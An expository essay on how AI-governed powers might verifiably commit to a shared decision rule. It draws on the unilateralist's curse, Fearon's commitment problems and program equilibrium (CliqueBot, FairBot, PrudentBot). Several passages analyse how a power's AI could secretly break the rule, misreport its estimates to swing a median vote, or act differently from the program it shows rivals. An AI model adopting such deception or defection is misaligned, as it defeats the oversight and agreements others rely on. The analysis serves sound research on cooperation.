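# Verifiable commitment to a shared decision rule among powers run by AI systems

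## Why powers that agree on a decision rule may still break it

An AI-governed power is a state, company or other actor with large independent means in which AI systems make or carry out the major decisions. Several such powers might agree on a shared decision rule, a procedure fixed in advance that turns their separate judgments into one binding decision on whether anyone may act. For example, they might vote on each irreversible step that one of them proposes, or use the median of their estimates of its value. A power's commitment to the rule is verifiable if it can give the others good reason to believe that it will obey the rule when the result goes against it. Game theorists call a promise credible if others have good reason to believe it even when breaking it would benefit whoever made it.

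AI-governed powers do not exist yet. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI*, which concerns AI agents and international agreements, lists espionage, intelligence analysis, military decision-making, cyberwarfare and economic planning among the tasks such agents may come to do. A state counts as AI-governed if AI systems carry out its orders, even if ministers still sign them. The problem of keeping agreements is much older than AI, and most of the theory in this section comes from writers who had human governments in mind.

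### The case for a shared rule

Suppose that three powers could each carry out the same irreversible project alone. Its true value to the world is −1 in some unit, so it should not happen, but none of the three knows this. Each estimates the value with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A power's estimate is therefore positive only when its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of 15.9%.

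If any power may act alone, the project goes ahead unless all three estimates are negative. The probability that all three are negative is 0.841³, or about 60%, so there is a 40% chance that somebody goes ahead. If instead the median estimate must be positive, the project goes ahead only if at least two of the three powers wrongly estimate that its value is positive, and the chance falls to about 6.8%. The table adds a unanimity rule and a second project whose true value is +1.

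| The project goes ahead if | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| any one estimate is positive | 40.4% | 99.6% |
| the median estimate is positive | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| all three estimates are positive | 0.4% | 59.6% |

The first row illustrates the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several parties can act alone, the party with the most optimistic estimate decides, so harmful acts happen too often. If *N* agents face a project of negative value *V*, and *F* is the cumulative distribution function of their errors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. With *V* = −1 and standard normal errors, this is about one half for four agents, and it approaches certainty as *N* grows. Bostrom and colleagues derive the result for agents who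 all want the common good and whose errors are as often too low as too high. They also point out that when every party holds a veto, the party with the most pessimistic estimate decides, so good projects fail too often, as the bottom right-hand cell of the table shows.

A careful power could correct for some of this by itself. It can ask what the project is likely to be worth if its own estimate is the highest of all, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than he thinks the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that agents with a standard normal prior over the project's value should each act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. But each agent must know roughly how many others there are and assume that they apply the same correction. Voting is simpler and does better. In a five-agent version of the model, majority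 voting, which in effect uses the median estimate, did almost as well as an agent who knew the true value.

Not everyone accepts that the curse is worth lifting. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor a norm of conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in arguing against them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks that existing institutions often contain the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually send it on to the next stage, because later stages exist to catch the dangerous ones. He expects the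 curse to matter most in rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has no such protection, and he thinks future AI fits all three categories.

It seems right to divide the cases by whether others could reverse or contain the step if it went wrong. Many of the mavericks who are now remembered kindly took steps that others could have reversed or contained. Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and nobody managed to reverse the result. If an AI-governed power carries out an irreversible project, nobody else will have a later chance to stop it, so the argument for deciding together is strong in such cases.

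### The power that loses the vote

In the three-power example, all of the rule's benefit comes from cases where a single outvoted power believes the project is worthwhile but holds back. Exactly one estimate is positive in about 34% of cases, and these cases account for the whole difference between the 40.4% and the 6.8% in the table. If one of the three powers intends to go ahead whenever its own estimate is positive, while the other two respect the vote, the chance that the bad project happens rises from 6.8% to about 18%.

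Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but is resolved to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that there may be grounds for excluding the fifth nation, since it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own, and since exclusion might encourage nations to comply. That may well be fair, but it helps only if the other four know the fifth nation's intentions, and a government that plans to ignore an unfavourable result has good reason to hide this until after the vote.

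How a power acts after losing a vote depends on its aims and on how accurate it thinks the others' estimates are. Suppose the three powers estimate the project's value at +0.5, −1.2 and −1.6, so the first is outvoted. If it wants what the others want and believes their estimates are as accurate as its own, then its best guess at the project's value, setting aside any prior opinion, is the average of the three, −0.77. The power has learned something from the vote and no longer wants to go ahead, so it gives up nothing by obeying.

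Now suppose that the outvoted power distrusts the others. It thinks their errors have a standard deviation of 3 and its own have a standard deviation of 1, perhaps because it considers their AI systems inferior or suspects them of reporting low numbers on purpose. If it combines the estimates in the standard way for estimates of unequal quality, it gives each of the others' estimates one-ninth the weight of its own, and the combined figure becomes +0.15. The power now has a reason to break the rule, even though it still cares only about the common good and reasons correctly from what it believes.

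An outvoted power also gains by breaking the rule if going ahead would bring it something worth more than 0.77 to itself alone, such as a lasting military lead, even if it accepts that the project is bad for the world as a whole. A power with different values may not regard the others' estimates as evidence about anything it cares about. Two AI systems might agree on every physical consequence of a project and still disagree about whether those consequences are good, in which case they have no estimates of a common quantity to average.

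People have sometimes kept a shared rule without anyone to enforce it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers together, and, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. But these scientists belonged to one profession, and a researcher who complied lost only some months of work. We can be much less confident that a rival power would comply if it would lose a permanent advantage by doing so. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for how an outvoted party should behave under the rule is "comply in action, defy in thought". They offer it as a moral norm to agents who already care about the common good, so it gives the other powers no assurance about an agent who does not.

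### Why states cannot bind themselves

Political scientists have studied the same difficulty as an explanation of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing reasons why rational states fail to reach one. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is that they face commitment problems, in which a bargain that everyone prefers to conflict fails because at least one party would later have an incentive to break it.

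The second answer needs neither ignorance nor greed. Consider two states, A and B, that divide a flow of benefits worth 1 each year. Both value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, which makes the entire future worth 10. A war would cost each of them 1 and give the winner everything from then on. A is growing stronger: it would win a war this year with a probability of 40%, but from next year on with a probability of 80%. (The model is Fearon's; the numbers are only for illustration.)

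If the two fight this year, B can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 and A can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. A permanent division that gives B 55% of the benefits would be worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A, so both should prefer it to war. But next year B could expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from fighting, so A will be able to demand 90% of the benefits and B will have to accept. Today A can credibly offer at most all of this year's benefit and a tenth of every later year's, which is worth 1.9 to B. B foresees this and attacks now, because 1.9 is well below the 5 it can expect from fighting. Both would gladly have signed a treaty that held A to 45% for ever, but it would not have bound A once A was strong. Fearon makes the general point that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack.

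Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several apparently different causes of war share this structure. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the growth in what one side could secure for itself by force exceeds the surplus that peace leaves to be shared. In the example, what A could secure by force grows from 3 this year to 7 next year. That 7 is worth 6.3 today, so the growth is 3.3. The surplus from peace is only 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, and no promise A can make will cover the difference.

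Powell's treatment of disputes over things that cannot be divided is even closer to the case of a shared decision rule. Two states that want the same indivisible territory could draw lots for it, with the same odds that each would have in a war, and both would be better off for avoiding the fighting. But the loser might not accept the draw. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can refuse to abide by the result. Whether to take an irreversible step is also a question with no halfway answer, and a vote on it has the same weakness if the losing side can ignore the result.

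The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states that compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its author thinks it more than 50% likely that a country which developed such a system alone would go on to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no other country could constrain it. The author reached that figure by judgement, without a calculation. If it is even roughly right, the commitment problem is severe, because other countries could not enforce earlier promises once one country had the advantage. The problem would be worse still if the step forbidden by a shared decision rule were the one that produced the advantage, because breaking the rule would then also protect the violator from punishment.

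### The choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest case has two powers, each of which must choose a policy before any vote. A power can *keep* the rule, holding back whenever the vote goes against it, or *break* the rule, going ahead regardless. The table gives the first power's payoff for each combination of policies. The second power's payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged.

| | The other keeps the rule | The other breaks the rule |
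|---|---|---|
| **This power keeps the rule** | *R* = 2 | *S* = −1 |
| **This power breaks the rule** | *T* = 3 | *P* = 0 |

If both powers keep the rule, they avoid most of the bad projects and receive 2 each (*R*). If both break it, the unilateralist's curse returns and they receive 0 each (*P*). If only one breaks it, that power receives 3 (*T*), because it benefits from the other's restraint and also takes the private prize, while the power that kept the rule receives −1 (*S*). The units are arbitrary, but the order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

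With these numbers, a power always gains exactly 1 by breaking the rule. If the other power keeps the rule, breaking it yields 3 and keeping it yields 2. If the other power breaks the rule, breaking it yields 0 and keeping it yields −1. Estimating the other's honesty therefore does not help. Even a power that is 99% sure the other will keep its word does better by 1 if it breaks its own.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. If both powers keep the rule, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by breaking it. If only one keeps the rule, that power can raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by breaking it too. If both break the rule, neither can gain by switching alone, so mutual breaking is the game's only Nash equilibrium, even though both powers would be better off, with 2 each instead of 0, if both kept the rule. A signed agreement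 that leaves the payoffs unchanged does not alter this.

There are two familiar solutions. Someone might punish a power that breaks the rule. An expected penalty greater than 1 would be enough here, but among independent powers there may be nobody able to impose it. Or the game might repeat. Suppose each power keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and never keeps it again after that. A power that breaks the rule then receives 3 once and 0 from then on, while one that keeps it receives 2 every round. Keeping the rule is then worthwhile as long as each power values the next round at least one-third as much as the present one. Repetition may well sustain cooperation over trade or fishing limits, but it does little for irreversible steps. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However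 long they expect to be neighbours, the threat of retaliation is useless, because whoever is shot first cannot carry it out.

Real rivals may not often be in so bad a position. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every peaceful bargain, and he notes that even the leaders of July 1914 do not seem to have reasoned that way. Breaking the rule while the other keeps it might also be worth only 1 to a power that seeks no private prize and trusts the other's estimates. Mutual keeping is then a Nash equilibrium, as mutual breaking still is, and the two powers need only assure each other that they mean to keep the rule. Fearon thinks a small number of states should be able to do this by talking. But a power whose true payoff from betrayal is 3 would like the other to believe it is 1, and would say the same reassuring things. The other power cannot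 tell which payoff is the true one from talk alone, so if it is prudent it has to plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma even if it is not certain of being in one.

### What changes when the decision-maker is software

If a power's decision process is software, another party could conceivably copy it, read it and run it through a thousand lost votes to see what it does before agreeing to anything. Nobody can do that with a foreign cabinet, even if diplomats can question it and spies can read its papers. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model. By that measure software might do much better than a cabinet, though she doubts that large and opaque AI systems would be easy for others to interpret. *Treaty-Following AI* contains a related proposal, in which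 states would deploy AI agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Leskelä notes that a better ability to commit makes threats more effective as well as promises. It also doesn't remove the temptation in the table above, where breaking the rule still earns 1 more than keeping it if the opponent's choice is already settled. But a program that can read the other side's program before acting, as in the theory of program equilibrium, can base its choice on what it reads, so a power that planned to break the rule could no longer count on the other to keep it.

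## Conditional commitment by programs that read each other

A power might try to escape the Prisoner's Dilemma by promising to keep the rule if the other power keeps it, but such conditional promises can contradict one another. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 lower than the other. Similarly, if one power promises to do whatever the other does, and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. If each promises to copy the other, both keeping the rule and both breaking it would satisfy the promises equally well.

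Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each party's commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each retailer's advertisement must then specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might print. Such conditions are easy to write when the commitments are computer programs, because a program's text exists before the program acts, and another program can read it.

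### The program game

Open-source game theory is the study of games between programs that can inspect each other's code. It starts from an ordinary game, such as the choice between keeping and breaking a rule, and turns it into a program game with four steps:

1. Each party writes a program and submits it without having seen the others.
2. Each program receives the text of every submitted program.
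3. Each program runs and outputs an action in the original game.
4. The parties take these actions and receive the payoffs that the original game assigns to them.

The second step relies on a program being both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) credits this point to John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design.

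Every program must also be guaranteed to stop and output an action. The most obvious way to use another program's text is to run it, but Howard (1988) points out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that if both programs do this, neither finishes, because each needs the other's output first. Tennenholtz uses a simple programming language without loops, and gives a very low payoff to any party whose program outputs no action.

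Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define the equilibrium of such a game for two parties. In slightly simplified notation, let run(*p*, *q*) be the action that program *p* outputs after reading program *q*, and let *u*₁ be the first party's payoff in the original game. If the first party submits *p* and the second submits *q*, the first party receives

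*U*₁(*p*, *q*) = *u*₁(run(*p*, *q*), run(*q*, *p*)),

and *U*₂ is the second party's payoff, calculated in the same way. The pair (*p*\*, *q*\*) is a program equilibrium if

*U*₁(*p*\*, *q*\*) ≥ *U*₁(*p*, *q*\*) for every program *p*, and *U*₂(*p*\*, *q*\*) ≥ *U*₂(*p*\*, *q*) for every program *q*.

A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the parties choose programs. The first party's program *p* appears twice in the formula for that party's payoff, because it determines the party's action and because the other program reads it. So a party that changes its program may also change what the other party does, which is impossible in the original game.

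### Cooperating with an identical program

The simplest program that exploits this keeps the rule if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise breaks the rule. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it to an unpublished 1984 article by McAfee and to Howard, and then to Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies.

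With the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a power that submits CliqueBot, or one of two programs that ignore the other's text, receives the following:

| This power submits | The other submits "always keep" | The other submits "always break" | The other submits CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always keep" | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| "always break" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If both powers submit CliqueBot, the two programs find that their texts are identical and keep the rule, so each power receives 2. If one power submits any other program, CliqueBot finds a difference and breaks the rule. The deviating power then receives −1 if its own program keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it, both worse than 2. This holds however the other program is written, because CliqueBot checks only whether the texts match. Two copies of CliqueBot are therefore a program equilibrium.

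This is consistent with the argument that breaking the rule always earns 1 more than keeping it, because that argument applies only when the other power's action is fixed. A power that replaces CliqueBot with "always break" gains 1 from its own change of action but loses 3 because the other power's program also stops keeping the rule.

Mutual breaking is still an equilibrium, because no program earns more than 0 against a power that submits "always break". Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which no party randomises is also an equilibrium of the program game. But in the table CliqueBot never does worse than "always break", so a power risks nothing by submitting it against an opponent it distrusts. Talk also becomes useful, because the two powers only have to agree on one text, and a power that agreed on CliqueBot but submitted something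 else would receive at most 0 instead of 2. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, who can talk freely and are fairly likely to end up signing the same one.

Howard describes a tournament in which each player meets every other player once in a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. With five copies of his self-recognising program and five programs that always defect, the defectors score 9 each and the self-recognising programs score 13 each. Both kinds of program get 1 point against a defector, but the self-recognising programs get 2 against each other.

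CliqueBot needs access to its own text to compare it with another program's. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, since that copy would need to contain another, and so on without end. Howard solves this by writing a program in two halves. The first half consists of instructions, and the second half is the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted passage, and that the rest of it is the quoted passage in quotation marks. The program therefore needs to store only half of its text, which it uses twice. Howard's BASIC version takes 37 lines: 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a line that marks the end. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a quine. Alternatively, the machine that runs the programs can supply each with its own text, as in Tennenholtz's version.

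Howard points out that the two programs need not be identical throughout, which answers the objection that identical programs are really one player with no game left between them. Each program could find the subroutine that the other uses for this particular game and compare only that with its own, even if everything else about them differs. He also notes that one could write two different programs that recognise each other but not themselves. This flexibility matters for AI-governed powers because rivals are unlikely to run the same AI system. They might still agree to install the same small module and use it to determine whether they obey a vote.

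### What the folk theorems add

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of a much more general result, a folk theorem that Tennenholtz proved for games that the parties play only once. A folk theorem is a result that, roughly, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each party gets at least what it could guarantee itself if all the others worked against it. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, in which the parties can punish a defector in later rounds.

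His theorem covers any number of parties. For each party *i* it uses a threat point *v*ᵢ, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold *i* if they choose their strategies against it and *i* then responds as well as it can:

*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s strategies of *u*ᵢ).

Tennenholtz shows that any combination of strategies that gives every party at least its threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. All the parties submit the same text, which lists each party's part in the agreed outcome and, for every party *i*, the strategies the others can use to hold *i* down to *v*ᵢ. When the program runs for one party, it compares the other parties' programs with its own text. If they all match, it outputs its party's part in the agreed outcome. If party *i*'s program differs, it outputs its party's part in punishing *i*, so *i* cannot get more than *v*ᵢ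 by deviating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 0 and the punishment is to break the rule, so the program is CliqueBot again.

The agreed outcome need not be fair. Suppose the first power always keeps the rule and the second keeps it one time in three. The first power then receives 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0 on average, and the second receives 2 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 2.67. The first power's payoff equals its threat point, so it cannot do better by submitting another program, and this outcome is a program equilibrium, like mutual restraint. The theorem also allows equilibria that harm everyone.

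The strategies in Tennenholtz's theorem can be random, but each program randomises independently of the others, so the programs can't achieve some good outcomes. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two parties each choose to fight or to relinquish. If both fight, they receive 2 each. If only one fights, it receives 10 and the other nothing. If both relinquish, neither receives anything. The parties could be two powers that claim the same indivisible territory. If each fights with probability *x*, each receives 10*x* − 8*x*² on average, which is at most 3.125, at *x* = 5/8. If they tossed one coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes, they would receive 5 each on average. Two separate coins can't replace the shared one, because sometimes both parties would fight and sometimes neither would.

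Kalai and colleagues' theorem closes this gap for two parties. Their equilibria reach every payoff that a joint lottery over outcomes can produce, provided that each party gets at least its threat point. Each party's commitment contains a description of the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one party draws its number uniformly at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever number the other chose, so neither can bias the lottery alone. If the descriptions differ, each party takes its fall-back action, which it has drawn in advance from the strategy that holds the other down to its threat point. The parties randomize only when choosing their commitments, and the devices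 follow fixed rules. Each party may also make no commitment and play the original game. Kalai and colleagues remark that the same technique works for more than two parties if those who punish a deviator can also coordinate their punishment by a joint lottery.

Powell objected to drawing lots for a territory because the loser might refuse to accept the result. In a program game, the loser has already committed, through its program, to giving up the territory.

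### A median rule for three powers

Three powers, A, B and C, want to submit each irreversible project to a vote and go ahead only if the median of their estimates of its value is positive. Each would like to say that it will obey the median if the others do so too, and will otherwise act on its own estimate. The simplest way for a program to check whether the others "do so too" is to test whether their programs are identical to its own. All three powers could then submit this text:

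```
if program_A = program_B = program_C:
    go ahead only if median(estimate_A, estimate_B, estimate_C) > 0
otherwise:
    go ahead only if my_estimate > 0
```

The estimates enter as separate data, so the three powers can disagree about a project without making their programs different.

Suppose all three submit it, and their estimates of a project are +0.5 for A, −1.2 for B and −1.6 for C. The programs match and the median is −1.2, so nobody goes ahead, including A, even though its own estimate was positive.

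Now suppose that A submits a variant that goes ahead whenever A's own estimate is positive. The programs of B and C find a mismatch and fall back on their own estimates, which are both negative, so B and C hold back anyway and A goes ahead. The fallback does not hurt A in this vote. The variant hurts A only on other projects, where B or C alone has a positive estimate and no longer holds back. The three-power program can therefore deter A only if A has to submit its program text before it knows which votes it will lose, and the same text then governs many projects.

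The unilateralist's curse example illustrates the strength of this deterrent. Assume that half of all projects are worth +1 to every power and half are worth −1, with the same random errors in the estimates as before. If all three powers submit the program, each gets an average of 0.432 per project. If A submits the variant, all three act on their own estimates and the average falls to 0.296. If B and C had instead submitted programs that followed the median whatever A did, A's variant would have reduced the average only to 0.387.

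So A loses 0.137 per project by running the variant against the conditional program, about three times the 0.046 it loses against unconditional obedience. The median rule matters only when exactly one power is optimistic. If the others obey unconditionally, the rule fails only when that power is A, but if they run the conditional program, it fails whichever power is optimistic. A power that expected to gain 0.1 per project from acting freely would therefore break the rule if the others obeyed unconditionally, but keep it if they submitted the conditional program. A power that expected to gain 0.2 would break the rule in both cases, and the other two would have to write a harsher response, such as sanctions, into the program.

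Another difficulty is that the fallback deters A only if B and C cannot change their programs once A has submitted its variant. At that point, B and C would get 0.387 if their programs kept obeying the median, but 0.296 if the programs switched to the fallback. If B and C could still change their programs, they would want to call off the punishment, and A could count on that.

A program equilibrium also protects only against a power that deviates alone. A and B might both gain by switching to a new text together. Barasz and colleagues mention work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on equilibria that are safe from such coalitions. Under a median rule, two powers that agree can already decide any vote, so they have one less reason to make such a pact.

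### Honest estimates

The program fixes how the three powers respond to their estimates, but it does not ensure that the estimates are honest. Using the median gives some protection. If A exaggerates its +0.5 to +10 in the example above, the median is still −1.2, whereas the average would rise from −0.77 to +2.4 and a rule that used it would approve the project. But A can sometimes change the result. Suppose A's true estimate is −0.5, B's is +0.3 and C's is −1.2, so the median is −0.5. If A expects the project to give it a military lead worth more to it than 0.5, it can report +0.4 instead. The median becomes +0.3, and all three identical programs approve a project that two of the three powers believe to be harmful.

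*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theory to parties that already hold private information when they commit. Conditional commitments can then reach exactly the payoffs that are feasible, give each party at least what it could secure given what it knows, and are incentive compatible, meaning that no party can gain by behaving as if it knew something else. Reading each other's code does not remove this last condition, so either the shared decision rule has to give the powers a reason to report their estimates honestly, or the powers need some way to check those estimates against evidence.

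*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* explores the second possibility. It criticises earlier work on program equilibrium for neglecting private information, and introduces commitment devices that can reveal such information conditionally. A power might use one to disclose the evidence behind its estimate only if the others disclose theirs. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, these devices let the parties reach outcomes that are efficient given all the facts, without a mediator. Each power would still need to know that the others' evidence was genuine.

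### Identical text and the program that acts

All these constructions compare program texts, so they treat a harmless difference the same way as a betrayal. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that two copies defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one, which has no effect on what the program does, or if one is in C++ and the other in Python. Howard had already seen that a few extra spaces would divide his programs into types that cooperate only among themselves, and Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". For the three powers, a security patch that B installed a day before the others would suspend the median rule for that day and trigger any sanctions in the programs.

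The powers could compare only one shared module, as Howard suggests, but the module would still have to match character by character. They could also give each program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues object that people would then have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and the programs could not recognise a new one that did. Later theorists therefore designed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate, or that run the other's code in a way that avoids the endless regress. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, take the second approach because they find Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

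The theory also assumes that the program a party submits is the one that acts for it. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs the programs to compute each party's strategy, but he points out that this computer need not have the authority to carry the strategies out. The model assumes that the parties take the actions their programs output. Two companies whose software agents trade on a common platform may come close to meeting this assumption, because the platform can execute the trades itself. A state that shows its rivals a program still controls its own armed forces and laboratories, and nothing in the theory ensures that they will follow the program.

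If a power can submit CliqueBot and then act in some other way, the Prisoner's Dilemma returns. The other power's program finds a matching text and follows the rule, while the first power breaks it and receives 3 instead of 2. Economists have studied this problem in human agents, whose employers can bind them with instructions that outsiders may not be able to see. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that delegation could not really change a game's equilibrium if the other side could not observe it. Fershtman and Kalai later argued that unobserved delegation can still matter a great deal under a stricter definition of equilibrium. Neither result would help B and C determine whether the program that A has shown them controls what A does.

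## Recognising cooperation in differently written programs

Rival powers will probably write their decision systems separately, in different languages and by different methods. CliqueBot compares program texts, so it would break the rule even if both systems were willing to keep it. Each power needs a program that responds to what the other program does, either by searching for a mathematical proof that the other will keep the rule or by running the other program and copying the result.

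### Keeping the rule on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which they credit to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot reads the other program and searches for a proof that the other will keep the rule when it faces FairBot. It keeps the rule if it finds a proof and breaks the rule otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can be used to reason about programs because any program's text can be coded as a number, which turns claims about programs into claims about numbers.

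FairBot keeps the rule against a program that always keeps it, because it finds a short proof that the program will do so. It breaks the rule against a program that always breaks it, because no such proof exists. The hard case is two FairBots, since each will keep the rule only after proving that the other will, and each proof seems to depend on the other. Critch reports having seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict what happens, and all of them, including him, got it wrong at first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% predicted that both programs would break the rule.

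In fact both keep the rule, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ be the statement that PA contains a proof of φ, and let PA ⊢ φ mean that it really does contain one. Löb's theorem is:

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that φ is true whenever φ has a proof, then PA can prove φ. The condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Most mathematicians would grant that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make it true, but by Löb's theorem, if PA could prove this implication, it could prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that if φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

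FairBot meets the condition because of the way it works. Let *A* be the statement that the first power's FairBot keeps the rule, and *B* the statement that the second power's does. The argument has four steps:

1. The second program keeps the rule if there is a proof that the first will, so □*A* → *B*. Similarly, □*B* → *A*.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of each, so □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*).
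3. Together these give □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), and PA can prove this from the texts of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ (*A* ∧ *B*).

A proof that both programs keep the rule therefore exists. Each program finds it and keeps the rule.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence Ψ, constructed to be equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then φ". If Ψ has a proof, PA can also prove that Ψ has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Together, these yield a proof of φ, and by the theorem's condition φ is then true. So if Ψ has a proof, φ is true. This conditional is equivalent to Ψ, so the argument proves Ψ, and φ follows.

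FairBot can't be exploited as long as PA proves only true statements. It keeps the rule only if it finds a proof that the other program does too, so it never receives −1. A program that breaks the rule against FairBot receives 0, because FairBot breaks it too. No program earns more than 2 against FairBot, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium. The two can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even search for proofs in different formal systems. An added comment or security patch makes no difference as long as FairBot can still prove what the altered program does.

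The argument extends to three powers that will each obey the median of their estimates only if they can prove that both of the others will. A proof that all three obey would lead each program to obey, so Löb's theorem applies as before. Their programs can be written differently, but the powers need a common definition of obeying the median that is precise enough to appear in a proof. They also have to agree on the rule themselves, because FairBot does not determine which rule to adopt. Barasz and colleagues remark that it is easier to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize. Linking the three programs is also risky, because if B cannot prove that C will obey, B stops obeying and then A does too, even if C was honest and merely hard to analyse.

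### PrudentBot

FairBot keeps the rule with a program that keeps it unconditionally, although it could earn 3 instead of 2 by breaking it. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which keeps the rule only if it finds proofs of two statements:

- the other program keeps the rule when it faces PrudentBot;
- the other program breaks the rule when it faces "always break".

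PrudentBot therefore breaks the rule against "always keep", which fails the second test. It keeps the rule with FairBot and with its own copies, and no program can exploit it. The test against a third program is essential, because a program that acts only on what it can prove about how the other treats it must keep the rule with "always keep" if it keeps the rule with FairBot.

PrudentBot has to look for the second proof in a stronger formal system, PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. When FairBot faces "always break", it breaks the rule because it finds no proof that its opponent will keep the rule. Proving that FairBot does this requires proving that PA contains no proof of a false statement. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that PA fails to prove something is also a proof that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

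Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's exploitation of unconditional cooperators with the example of a person with a cold, who owes the virus nothing for its "choice" not to mutate into something worse. But PrudentBot would also take an irreversible step against the wishes of a small state that obeys every vote on principle, because that state would not retaliate, and the other powers presumably want the rule to protect such a state. Critch and colleagues do suggest a benefit, which is that PrudentBots could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population and so leave unconditional defectors with nobody to exploit. Still, FairBot seems the better choice for a few powers that have already agreed on a rule.

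### Programs with limited time

No computer can run FairBot as described, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether PA proves it. Critch gives the program a limit *k*. The program checks every proof of up to *k* characters and breaks the rule if none of them shows that the other program will keep it. With a limit of 10 characters, it would find no such proof even against "always keep". It is also not obvious that two such programs would cooperate if *k* were large, because a proof about a search through proofs of up to *k* characters might need more than *k* characters.

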